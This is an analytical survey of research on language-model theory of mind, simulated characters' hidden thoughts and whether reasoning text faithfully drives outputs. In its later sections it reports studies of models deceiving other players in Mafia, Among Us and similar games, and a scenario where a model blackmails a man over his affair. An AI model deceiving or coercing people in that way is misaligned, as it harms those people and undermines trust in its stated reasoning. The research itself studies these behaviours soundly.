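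The two kinds of judge may often have disagreed about which guesses were wrong. In a separate sample, GPT-4o mini labeled 46.6 percent of questions as false beliefs. If it and the human majority had judged independently, both would have applied that label to about 23 percent of questions by chance. In the final set, both applied it to 30 percent, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. Requiring both judges to apply the label makes the 806 questions more reliable, but it also leaves many questions on which the judges were split among the remaining second-order questions, which "Sally's Shoes" treats as true beliefs.

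### Whether hiding thoughts causes misunderstandings

Shinoda and colleagues proposed that characters misread each other because each lacks information about the other. To test this, they generated conversations in four versions. For each version, GPT-4o mini judged 3,000 guesses and three people judged 200 by majority vote. The table shows the percentage they judged to be false beliefs.

| Hidden from the other character | GPT-4o mini | People |
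|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, goals and personality | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Thoughts only | 40.4 | 32.0 |
| Goals and personality only | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Nothing | 39.0 | 30.5 |

With goals and personalities already hidden, hiding thoughts as well raised the rate by 19 points according to people and by 0.6 points according to GPT-4o mini. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n guesses, is

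√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

This gives 4.8 points for people and 1.3 for GPT-4o mini. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 10 to 28 points for people and −2 to 3 for GPT-4o mini. They should be somewhat wider, because guesses from the same conversation are not independent, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by the small human sample. The human figure of 51.0 percent is also consistent with the 49.8 percent from the much larger sample of 4,438.

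The judges therefore seem to have applied different standards. The human judgments indicate that a character guesses about equally well when it can see the other's thoughts, the other's goals and personality, or both, and does worse only when it can see neither. GPT-4o mini's judgments indicate that only seeing goals and personality helps. Both sets of judgments support the broader claim that hiding everything causes more misunderstandings than hiding nothing, but whether seeing thoughts helps by itself depends on which judge is right.

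The bottom row also gives reason to be cautious about the "false belief" label. In that version, the model playing Ethan could read Liam's thought before writing its guess, yet judges still found false beliefs in 30 to 39 percent of cases. Some of these must come from small differences in wording, strict judging or a model that ignored what it could read. A researcher could measure how many of these cases come from the judges by mixing in guesses that only restate the other character's thought and counting how often the judges call them wrong.

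### Scores for people and models

Shinoda and colleagues asked experienced Mechanical Turk workers to answer 480 questions, 32 from each of 15 groups. Each of the five kinds of mental state had three groups: first-order, second-order and false-belief questions. The workers scored 87.3 percent on average.

This figure isn't quite comparable with the models' overall scores. False-belief questions make up a third of its weight, but in the models' scores they count only as part of the second-order questions. The table therefore uses the workers' average across the ten first-order and second-order groups, which is about 90.3 percent, with a standard error of a little under two points.

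| | First-order | Second-order | False beliefs only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 86.9 | 81.3 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.8 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 47.5 |
| Most words shared with the question | 37.1 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o (Gong and colleagues) | 85.2 | 79.3 | – | 82.2 |
| o3 (Gong and colleagues) | 85.6 | 78.1 | – | 81.7 |

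The first four rows of model and baseline scores come from the original ToMATO experiments and are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3.1 70B was the best of nine models, scoring about 12 points below people. Questions about false beliefs were the hardest for both people and models. Questions about knowledge were hard for the models in particular. GPT-4o mini answered 73.3 percent of first-order knowledge questions correctly, while people answered 31 of 32 correctly.

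Gong and colleagues later tested nine other models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best scored within about eight points of people. Models that write a reasoning trace scored lower than counterparts that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes one, scored 74.9 percent, compared with 78.2 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 8B, which has both modes, scored 64.8 percent with reasoning and 70.5 without. Making o3 and o4-mini reason more had little effect on their ToMATO scores.

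Gong and colleagues conclude that skills from mathematics and coding don't carry over to social reasoning. But they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could, and a simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that some models ran out of tokens before answering. When they made Qwen3 8B stop thinking after it had repeatedly written "wait", its score rose to 70.0 percent, about what it scored without thinking. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which uses different tests, reaches a more favorable conclusion about reasoning models.

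### Shoes-of-Others prefilling

To raise scores without training, Shinoda and colleagues designed the prefill "Let's put ourselves in Ethan's shoes", in which the name changes with the question. They call this Shoes-of-Others prefilling in the version they published in March 2026.

The gain on first-order questions was under two points for Llama 3 70B, but 12.6 points for the 8B version. The larger model had more room to improve on second-order questions, where its score rose from 74.9 to 79.3 percent on those not labeled false-belief and from 62.7 to 67.0 percent on those labeled false-belief. Much of the benefit came from reasoning before answering. On false beliefs, Llama 3 8B scored 32.8 percent with no prefill, 50.6 with Shoes-of-Others and 51.2 with "Let's think step by step".

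Llama 3 8B's average score fell sharply when the name was removed from the sentence, from 62.8 percent with "Ethan's shoes" to 29.4 percent with "others' shoes" and 16.2 percent with "shoes of others". Random guessing would give 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer with the last wording. The comparison shows that the exact wording matters, but it exaggerates how much the name helps the model take Ethan's perspective.

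Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the model's reasoning more faithful. They had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of Llama 3 8B's answers, one with each prefill, where both had made the correct choice. They told GPT-4o mini to solve the question itself and compare both answers with its own. The Shoes-of-Others answer won 18.2 percent of the comparisons, lost 14.3 percent, and tied the rest. This measures whether the reasoning looks correct, not whether it led Llama 3 8B to its choice.

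### Shortcuts

A model might do well on ToMATO without understanding the characters. The simplest shortcut, picking the option that shares the most words with the question, scores 36.8 percent. That is well above chance but far below any of the stronger models. The shortcut does beat Llama 3 8B on false beliefs.

Shinoda and colleagues also looked for single words that appeared unusually often or unusually rarely in right answers. These words made up 1.16 percent of the vocabulary in ToMATO's options, compared with 3.34 to 6.04 percent in three other tests. We would expect a lower share because ToMATO reuses the same thoughts as right and wrong answers.

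Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight theory-of-mind datasets. They asked a language model to suggest shortcuts, turned each one into a simple program and ran it on questions held back for the purpose. A rule h counts as a shortcut if its accuracy A(h) meets the condition

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

where A₀ is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the most common answer. The result also has to be statistically significant. A second check measures how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predict whether it is right.

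Four of the eight datasets failed. In Hi-ToM, which asks where characters think an object is, one rule was right 95 percent of the time by answering with wherever the object was when the first character named in the question left the room. ToMATO passed, but with four options, the first check flags a rule only if it reaches about 45 percent accuracy. The shared-words rule would therefore pass even though it beats guessing by 12 points.

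Shortcuts matter most when researchers use a dataset for training. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Hi-ToM and a similar dataset. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7 to 79.2 percent, while its written reasoning became 88 percent shorter. Lu and colleagues infer that models may be able to pass such tests without working through anyone's mental state. They did not test on ToMATO, and both of their training datasets failed the later audit.

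Even when the questions pass an audit, a model can choose the right answer without having worked out which character believes what, a general objection that *OmniToM* (2026) raises. A useful control for ToMATO would be to give the model being tested only the quoted line and the four options. The role-playing model had instructions to base each line on the thought before it, so the line and the thought may match closely enough for a reader to answer without the rest of the conversation.

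### Differences between personalities

Models generally scored lower on questions about characters whose prompts described them as unconscientious, introversive, disagreeable or neurotic. On second-order questions, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 63.0 percent for neurotic characters and 71.0 percent for stable ones, while Llama 3 70B scored 65.6 and 72.3 percent.

Shinoda and colleagues take this as a sign that models are not robust to differences in personality. But the traits did not vary independently. All five of ToMATO's 15 combinations that include neuroticism also include unconscientiousness, so part of the gap for neurotic characters may be due to unconscientiousness. The comparison also covers only models, and these characters may be just as hard for people to understand. For example, an introverted character who says little about their feelings gives any reader less evidence of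 them.

Shoes-of-Others prefilling raised Llama 3 70B's scores on second-order questions to 68.1 percent for neurotic characters and 77.0 percent for stable ones, and it widened the gap between them.

### Training on more questions of the same kind

Shinoda and colleagues used the same method to generate 7,000 new questions and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. The model's score rose from 50.3 to 74.6 percent on ToMATO questions whose scenarios came from the same sources as the training questions, and from 44.8 to 67.9 percent on those with scenarios from other sources. But its score fell from 63.9 to 46.7 percent on SocialIQa, a test of everyday social understanding.

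The model had evidently learned something specific to ToMATO. Some of the fall may also come from a change in format. The researchers had the untrained model choose from a list of all the options, but they did not show the fine-tuned model the options and instead took the one it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

Zhong and colleagues got much higher scores. They generated 5,000 new ToMATO-style questions, selected 2,500 and used them to train the small model Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning, earning one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. Its score on the original ToMATO rose from 67.5 to 90.0 percent, and a version with an extra reward for tracking whose mind the question was about reached 91.9 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 87.9 percent.

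These scores are above the published human average of 87.3 percent but about level with the comparable human average of 90.3 percent. The model had also trained on 2,500 questions of the same kind. It could have learned how the role-playing model tends to phrase a thought at a given moment, which would help on this test but not with real people.

To see whether the trained models relied on the right details, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 change a few words in each story so that a different answer became correct. The model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 90.0 to 85.3 percent, and the one trained only on answers fell from 87.9 to 73.8. If a is the accuracy on the original questions and b the accuracy on the altered ones, at least a + b − 1 of the pairs must have both answers right. Dividing by a gives the smallest possible share of the originally correct answers that stayed correct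 after the change:

(a + b − 1) / a

This is 84 percent for the first model and 70 percent for the second. The first model, at least, was mostly responding to the content of the story.

The untrained model's score rose from 67.5 to 82.0 percent when Zhong and colleagues gave it the trained model's written reasoning with the final answers removed. Reasoning therefore seems to help on ToMATO when training has adapted it to the task, even though general-purpose reasoning did not help the models that Gong and colleagues tested.

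Transfer from another dataset was still weak. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, a set of short stories with questions about beliefs and attitudes, the model gained only 2.9 points on ToMATO. With ordinary fine-tuning on OpenToM instead, it lost 10.7 points.

### How good an answer key a generated thought is

Llama 3 70B generated ToMATO's answers by playing both characters, and Llama models were also tested on them. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparisons between Llama models and others unfair. A Llama model may assign a high probability to a thought because it would have generated something similar.

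Writing the conversations does not seem to give a model a decisive advantage. Llama 3 70B chose the thoughts it had written only 76.0 percent of the time, and GPT-4o later did better. Being from the same family as the author is not enough to do well either, since Llama 3 8B was the weakest of the original nine models. GPT-4o may also have benefited from a smaller model in its family approving every question. Researchers could measure these effects by having several models write conversations and then testing each model on all of them. If each did unusually well on its own conversations, the excess would be the advantage of having written them.

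A more basic problem is that each right answer comes from a single random sample. Given the same conversation, Llama might have written that Ethan thinks Liam is taking charge, and B would then have been the right answer. Gong and colleagues had a related problem when they made models reason before seeing the options. This helped on Hi-ToM, where the answer is a location, but not on ToMATO, where the models often reached reasonable answers that were not among the options. Rerunning each turn many times would show how consistently the same conversation produces the same answer. Questions with very mixed results would need partial credit, or should not be in the test.

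The high human score is only partial evidence that the answer key is right. People choose the intended answer about nine times in ten, so the key usually matches what readers infer. But the test includes only questions whose answers a majority of people had already approved, which makes later agreement more likely.

The same filter may also remove the thoughts that characters hide best. Suppose Ethan hides his resentment of Liam's offer so well that nothing he says reveals it. Readers of the transcript would have no reason to choose the resentful thought over three friendlier ones, so they would probably reject the question. If his words hinted at the resentment, the question would pass. This is an inference from how the filter works, and Shinoda and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, most of the private thoughts in ToMATO can be inferred from what the characters say, and a high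 score is weak evidence that a model can detect deliberate concealment.

To check whether this happens, researchers could show readers the hidden thought and the spoken line for a sample of accepted and rejected questions, and ask whether the character was hiding something. If concealment were more common among the rejected questions, those would be worth keeping as a separate set. A careful reader who has only the transcript should often answer these questions with "there is no way to tell", so the test would need that as a fifth option.

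## Comparing generated thoughts with authors, people and known facts

ToMATO's correct answers are thoughts that a model generated. Other researchers have compared generated thoughts with standards outside the model, such as a novelist's text, people's judgments and reports, or the hidden facts of a game. A thought that matches a novel fits the author's idea of the character, and one that matches people's reports is a thought that a real person might have. In a game, the hidden facts show whether a belief is true, but a false belief can still be reasonable.

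### Thoughts hidden in novels

In *Guess What I am Thinking*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called ROLETHINK by masking characters' thoughts in novels. A model receives a profile of the character and the text before the thought, and has to supply the missing thought. The published version has 6,058 items from 76 books.

Each of the 4,189 items in the gold set uses the character's own monologue from the book as the reference answer. GPT-4o found candidate passages, and human reviewers kept only complete thoughts that led to something the character did next. In one item from George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, Queen Cersei asks Ned Stark whether he loves his children. In the masked thought, Ned wonders what he would do if another child threatened their lives, and prays that he never finds out.

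The silver set has 1,869 items, each covering a moment when the author does not state the character's thought. The references come from character analyses in the CliffsNotes and SuperSummary study guides. GPT-4o summarized the motives in each analysis and chose the point in the chapter where the character might have had them in mind. In one item, Tyrion Lannister stands in front of his father with a crossbow, and the reference is a long monologue about a lost love and a lifetime of contempt. Matching it would show that a model's interpretation of Tyrion agrees with the study guides, which may differ from George R. R. Martin's.

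Some gold references may not be the author's monologue either. The second of the two gold items that Xu and colleagues print attributes a thought to Stannis Baratheon, but Martin's published novels have no chapters from Stannis's point of view. The words closely follow a speech that Stannis makes aloud, although the reviewers had instructions to reject spoken dialogue.

### How MIRROR builds a thought

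Xu and colleagues also propose a method for writing these thoughts, called MIRROR, which has three steps.

1. **Memory recall.** The model reads the scene and lists past events that the character would connect with it, 2.6 on average. Software has already divided the character's earlier story into chunks of about 1,000 tokens, and it retrieves the chunks closest in meaning to each event. Searching with the scene itself could miss an important memory that has little wording in common with it.
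2. **Theory-of-mind thinking.** The model lists the people, groups and surroundings that might react to what the character does, and predicts each reaction. When Jon Snow considers deserting the Night's Watch to join his brother Robb's rebellion, the model predicts that Robb would be encouraged, that Jon's commander would be disappointed and that the Watch would hunt him down.
3. **Reflection and summary.** The model discards whatever is irrelevant and turns the rest into a single thought.

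The table shows how human raters scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's thoughts, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What the model works from | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| A short introduction to the character | 2.47 | 3.62 |
| The introduction and three retrieved passages | 2.61 | 3.82 |
| The character's whole story so far | 2.87 | 4.12 |
| MIRROR | 3.17 | 4.40 |

Most of MIRROR's benefit depends on memory. Removing the recall step lowered the gold score from 3.17 to 2.36, slightly below the score for the short introduction alone. Removing the predicted reactions instead lowered it to 2.58, and removing the summary lowered it to 2.92. Predicting Robb's reaction seems to help only when the model can also recall Jon's past.

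Better thoughts were also associated with more accurate predictions of what characters do. On LifeChoice, which tests predictions of the decisions characters made in their books, Gemini was right 59.1 percent of the time without writing a thought, 62.9 percent after a thought based on the short introduction, and 65.7 percent after a MIRROR thought.

### Why silver scores are higher

With MIRROR, the models scored about 3 on gold and mostly above 4 on silver. Xu and colleagues explain that reproducing a particular thought is harder than writing a plausible one. This must be part of the reason, but the raters also judged the two sets differently. For gold items, they compared the model's thought with the author's and could give a 4 only if it contained every element of the original. The instructions for silver items include the profile, the scene and the model's thought, but not the reference.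 A silver score of 4 therefore means that the thought seemed well motivated, whether or not it agreed with the study guides.

Two automatic measures do compare the thoughts with the references in both sets. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The other measure is a classifier's estimate of how likely one text is to imply the other. Gemini's MIRROR thoughts scored 16.0 on gold and 18.1 on silver with ROUGE-L, and 39.9 and 46.6 with the classifier. The silver scores are higher here too, but the silver references are about three times as long, which can affect both measures.

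A gold score of 3 means that the generated thought contained most elements of the one the author wrote. That is respectable, because a scene usually allows more than one thought. Giving the same task to people who know the books up to that point would show how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

Three literary experts also read 100 thoughts from each method. They found the models' thoughts more logical than the references but less emotionally complex. The models portrayed open anger or fear better than conflicted loyalty or suppressed guilt, which are the feelings a character is most likely to hide.

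It is unclear which books some of these scores describe. In their first preprint, Xu and colleagues used only Martin's series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, with 405 gold and 211 silver items. The published version has ten times as many items, but all 90 of its scores for GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B match the preprint's once the second decimal is dropped. With MIRROR, for example, GPT-4o's human ratings are 3.0 and 4.2 in the preprint and 3.06 and 4.22 in the published version. The published scores for Qwen3 32B match the preprint's scores for a different model, Qwen2.5 72B. New data would not produce so many matches, so the scores for these four models probably still describe the original 616 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not in the preprint, so its scores are a safer guide to the larger dataset.

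### Whether the models already knew the books

A model trained on *A Game of Thrones* might recall Ned's thoughts from the text instead of inferring them. To test for this, Xu and colleagues compared models' scores on the older books in their study with scores on six books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Scores on older books with fewer than 5,000 reviews on reading websites were about the same as scores on the new books, so the researchers say they kept only books below that number.

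Their printed list of the 76 books doesn't fit this description. It includes *The Hunger Games*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and three Harry Potter novels, which have far more than 5,000 reviews on large reading websites. If the list is right, most of the test consists of popular books the filter should have removed.

In the gold set, Gemini's MIRROR thoughts scored only 8.5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, so the models were not simply reciting the novels. But even without reproducing a famous book's wording, a model may benefit from training data that reveals how the story ends or includes the study guides behind the silver references. Separate scores for the six new books would best show how well models infer thoughts that were not in their training data.

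### A simulated user with a changing mood

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, use a character's hidden thoughts to grade other chatbots. DeepSeek-V3 plays a person who wants emotional support, and the chatbot being tested tries to provide it. The person has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. On turn t, DeepSeek-V3 takes two steps:

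(eₜ, hₜ) = f₁(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

(aₜ, kₜ) = f₂(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ, hₜ)

S is the simulated person and c is the conversation so far. The model first updates the person's emotion score, e, and writes a hidden thought, h, about why it changed. It then uses this score and thought to write the person's reply, a, and another hidden thought, k, about what to say. The final emotion score is the chatbot's grade.

To validate this score, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that counseling researchers use to measure whether a helper seems understanding, respectful and sincere. In conversations with ten chatbots, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with the inventory and 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the dialogue.

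However, DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, filled in the questionnaire after reading the hidden thoughts it had written for the simulated person. It also gave the empathy ratings, using three scales that Gemini 2.5 Pro devised. As with the forms in Yang and Lee's town hall, high correlations show that one model's outputs are consistent with each other.

A smaller study did involve people. Four annotators read 100 conversation excerpts and decided whether the person's mood should rise or fall. The simulated user agreed with individual annotators 85.3 percent of the time and with the majority 90 percent, while the annotators agreed with each other only 78.5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than people do. Suppose that each annotator independently departs from the usual answer with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability

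(1 − q)² + q²

but a model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.12, these figures are 79 and 88 percent, close to the reported ones. The simulated user behaves much like a reader with conventional opinions.

This is good evidence of plausibility, at least for the direction of a mood. But the annotators read about a fictional person. A stricter test would be to ask people who are seeking support to report their mood after each message, and compare their answers with those of a simulated user with the same background.

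### The same behavior for different reasons

Social scientists use simulated people to predict how real groups would respond to a change, and they usually check whether the simulated people behave like the real ones. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, argue that this check is too weak when the purpose is to explain behavior. In their main example, a teenager drafts a post about having a bad day, then deletes it because two friends might share it with others. Another teenager never thinks of posting. Neither posts anything, but only the first has a problem that a better-designed platform could solve.

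The argument can be put as a sum over reasons. If s is the situation, a the action and r a possible reason, then

P(a | s) = Σ P(r | s) × P(a | r, s)

Many mixtures of reasons give the same total. Suppose 60 out of 100 real teenagers stay silent, 45 from fear and 15 from lack of interest. A simulation with 15 fearful and 45 uninterested teenagers would match the total of 60. But if a new privacy setting removed the fear, the simulation would predict at most 15 new posters, although there could be 45.

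Kim and Boggust add that the same reason can lead to opposite actions, since worries about privacy make some teenagers withdraw and others overshare. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes the same point about economic choices that Hu and colleagues made about theory-of-mind tests.

Kim and Boggust instead propose representational adequacy, the degree to which a simulated person's reasoning matches what members of the real group would say in that situation. Researchers would store each scenario with its reasoning text and action, then compare these records with participants' own accounts and existing research. They would also check whether each reason is as common in the simulation as in the group. Adequacy also depends on the claim being studied, so a simulation could be adequate for studying whether teenagers stay quiet for fear that what they say will spread beyond its intended audience,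 but useless for studying addiction to social media.

There is no formula for adequacy yet, and Kim and Boggust leave open how to measure it. People have limited access to their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's studies showed, and may prefer to give respectable ones. Checking a simulation against published research instead of people's own accounts would count any new reason the simulation suggested as an error.

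### Students thinking aloud

For one narrow task, researchers have compared thoughts generated by a model with words that people spoke while thinking. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 utterances from ten students who talked as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 was asked to act as a novice and write the student's next utterance. In one version, the prompt contained only what the student had just said. In the other, it also contained the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

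The researchers turned each utterance into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar GPT-4.1's version was to the student's. Similarity was 0.16 with the short input and 0.19 with the long one, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4.1 also stayed closer to the preceding text than the students did, by 0.22 with the short input and 0.44 with the long one. The extra information therefore made GPT-4.1 follow the preceding text much more closely, but made its version hardly more like the student's. At one point where a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote a complete solution.

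GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36 percent of the steps right, but the model predicted an average of 69 percent with the short input and 83 percent with the long one.

The low similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students would be at the same step. The prompt was also very simple and did not mention hesitation or typical mistakes. It is clearer that the generated thoughts were too orderly and confident, which agrees with what the literary experts noticed in ROLETHINK. A designer who wants Ethan's thoughts to sound worried may therefore need examples of real worried speech, because a longer profile might only make him more articulate.

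### Private beliefs in games with known roles

In Mafia, as in Werewolf, a secret minority tries to avoid being voted out by the other players. The software assigns the roles, so it can check every suspicion against the truth. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) had models play in groups of seven. After each public message, the software copied every surviving player's conversation and asked each copy questions, such as what role each other player had. Neither the questions nor the answers entered the real game.

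The main results come from 30 games in Russian played by DeepSeek models. In the first round, 91.6 percent of the players' guesses about roles were "Unknown", and the players identified only 1.5 percent of the Mafia members. By the second round, they identified 62.5 percent. They were also overconfident. When they reported confidence of 80 percent or more, their confidence averaged 89.6 percent, but they were right 61.4 percent of the time.

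A reader judging plausibility could easily miss these errors, because the Mafia's job is to make false suspicions look reasonable. In one game, two Mafia members criticized a player called Gray for how he interpreted the first night. Other players repeated the criticism, and five of the six survivors voted against Gray.

Bailey, one of the five, had ranked Gray as the most suspicious player while also reporting, with 75 percent confidence, that Gray was an innocent villager. Bailey's apparent belief depended on which question the software asked. Repeating the same question could also change the answer. Karpov and colleagues repeated questions five times at nine saved points, and 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the disagreement came from the introductions and the night actions. Researchers should therefore ask more than once before calling a private answer a belief.

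Karpov and colleagues also asked players whether others suspected them. The players said yes 1,105 times, but the other player's own answers showed suspicion in only 420 cases. The software checks these second-order guesses against another model's report, as in ToMATO, so it can't determine whether the suspicion was really there.

### Checking what players say in public

Roles are less useful for deciding whether a public statement is a lie. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) notes that a werewolf in a Chinese version of Werewolf can say something true. Researchers therefore need to compare each claim with what happened in the game. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) criticizes an earlier Werewolf test, WOLF, for relying on speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest.

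In the game Among Us, impostors secretly kill their crewmates. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2 and used Gemini to classify the deceptive statements. Gemini labeled 91.2 percent of them as vague or evasive and only 2.2 percent as outright falsehoods. The software also saved the players' private reasoning, but the analysis covers only what they said. Comparing the reasoning with the statements would help distinguish impostors who were deliberately vague from models that had nothing definite to say.

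*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou et al., 2026) checks private and public statements against the same fact. Ten models discussed a factual question, and three of them kept arguing for a false answer. After hearing it, the other seven gave the false answer in private on 51.6 percent of turns, but endorsed it in public on only 19.7 percent. In one discussion, a character called Grace privately said that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, though he was born in Amsterdam. In public, she only praised the others' confidence and asked for their reasons. A transcript of only the public statements would make the false answer look much less persuasive than it was.

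Researchers disagree about whether to use private text as evidence of deception. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan, announce a move and then make one. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, the private plan already included the break in more than 90 percent of cases. In another game, the figure for GPT-5.2 was 4.5 percent. Shi and colleagues call this self-reported premeditation, because the plan is itself text the model was asked to write.

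*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measures deception from messages and moves alone, in a game where one of four players knows which room is deadly. It excludes private thoughts because the models wrote each one on request, in a field they knew was being recorded. The eight models tested deceived the other players in 73 percent of games, under a broad definition that includes staying silent. Excluding private thoughts is safer for counting deceptive acts, but it removes a possible way to distinguish a player who meant to hide the danger from one who forgot to mention it, although the private thoughts might not settle that question either.

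### Why an accurate thought can be unfaithful

In the Mafia games, a player's private top suspect matched its next vote in 176 of 204 cases (86.3 percent), compared with 23.5 percent expected from random choice. The written suspicion cannot have led to the vote, because the software elicited it in a copy of the conversation and the player never saw it when voting.

The suspicion and the vote match because the same model produced both from nearly the same input. The written suspicion may still describe what led to the vote. But suppose a model votes for whoever the other players have accused most often, and names the same person when asked for a suspect. Its answers would match its votes, and would be correct whenever the group was right. If it explained its suspicion by pointing to a contradiction in the suspect's story, the contradiction could be real without having affected the vote.

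A thought can also be inaccurate but faithful. This may be true of a player who votes against Gray because of a mistaken belief that Gray is in the Mafia. Gray's own vote is harder to explain. Gray had privately labeled Logan as Mafia and Bailey as a villager, then voted against Bailey. Evidently, the private answer either left out something that affected the vote or would have changed if the software had asked again.

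Comparing generated thoughts with novels cannot settle the question either. A ROLETHINK model writes Ned's masked thought but not his next line, so the thought has no generated line to explain. Even if the thought matched Martin's text word for word, that would show only that the model knew or guessed what Martin had written.

Kim and Boggust make the same distinction for simulated people. If a reasoning text is unfaithful, a high score for adequacy means only that the model's rationalization resembles people's reasons. That may be enough for a researcher who wants a list of reasons to ask real teenagers about, but not for predicting what a new privacy setting would do. The simulated teenagers may all write that they fear being judged, but if something else in the model causes their silence, they could stay silent even after the setting removes everything they said they feared.

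## Testing whether the thought shapes the spoken line

A researcher can test whether fear keeps a simulated teenager silent by removing the fear from her reasoning text and seeing whether she then posts. Kim and Boggust suggest such edits but don't specify how to design the test. Researchers who study how models answer exam questions have worked on similar tests since 2023, and their methods need only small changes to apply to a character's lines.

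The model draws the spoken line from π(u | m, x), where m is the thought and x is the rest of the input. The tests rely on the fact that changing the thought can change the line. Ethan's profile, Liam's last remark and habits the model learned in training can also affect the line, both directly and through the thought, so even a thought that affects the line is only one of several influences.

### Replacing the thought

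The most direct test is to give the character a contrary thought. The researcher works on copies of the conversation, as in the forked-dialogue test for secrets.

1. Save the model's complete input up to the end of the thought.
2. Have the model write the line 100 times from this point.
3. Replace the thought with a contrary one, keep everything else the same, and have the model write 100 more lines.
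4. Ask a judge who cannot see the thoughts to sort all the lines into kinds chosen in advance.
5. Compare how common each kind is in the two batches.

If the model writes a plan before the thought, as HER's models do, the researcher must also replace the plan, because it may already contain a draft of the line. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a strict version of this replacement for a model that makes navigation decisions from images. The software replaces all of the model's reasoning with a fixed text about a right-turn exit sign and keeps the images, instructions and model the same.

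In an invented example, Liam offers to pay Ethan's overdue bills. Ethan's original thought is "I feel relieved that he offered", and the contrary thought is "I feel ashamed that he has to rescue me".

| Kind of line | After the relieved thought | After the ashamed thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Stall | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

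The size of the effect is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

D = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of lines of kind k after the original thought and the contrary thought, respectively. In the example, D is ½ × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.05) = 0.45. The sum is halved because a line that moves from "accept" to "refuse" would otherwise count twice. D runs from 0, when the two mixtures are identical, to 1, when they have no kind of line in common. A value of 0.45 means at least 45 of every 100 lines would have to change kind to turn one mixture into the other.

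Chance alone produces a value above zero. With the shares in the first column, two batches of 100 lines written after the same thought would differ by about 0.07 on average, and two batches of 20 by about 0.15. The researcher should therefore also generate two batches from the original thought and compare them.

A high value shows that the line depends on the thought's content, at least at this point in this conversation, but not that the thought explains the line. For example, the thought "I will turn him down" would probably have a large effect on the line, but it gives no reason for refusing. Part of the effect may also come from an instruction to base the line on the thought, such as the one in Shinoda and colleagues' prompt.

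A low value could mean that the thought did not influence the line, but it could also have other causes. Ethan's profile may determine the line so firmly that no single thought can change it. The kinds may be too coarse, so that the judge groups a warm acceptance with a stiff one. Or the model may have ignored the new thought because it did not fit what came before.

### Whose words to put in

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied how much the source of the replacement matters. In a scenario where a model can get its way by threatening to expose a man's affair, they inserted sentences into its reasoning that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The insertions had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, whether they were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning on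 another run.

Macar and colleagues then had the model itself write many possible sentences at the same point and kept those with the meaning they wanted. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. For Ethan, this would mean rerunning the thought until the model writes an ashamed one on its own. If it never does, the ashamed thought may be too far out of character to be a fair test.

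Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that reasoning taken from one decision can strongly influence a model's choice in another. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They took the prompt from one decision, added part of the model's reasoning from a different decision, and made the model choose a move immediately. Across 396 pairs of decisions, the move that went with the added reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they added, compared with only 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally made in the situation shown.

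Okcu and colleagues often changed the model's move by adding a single sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice if its move in the unedited run had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

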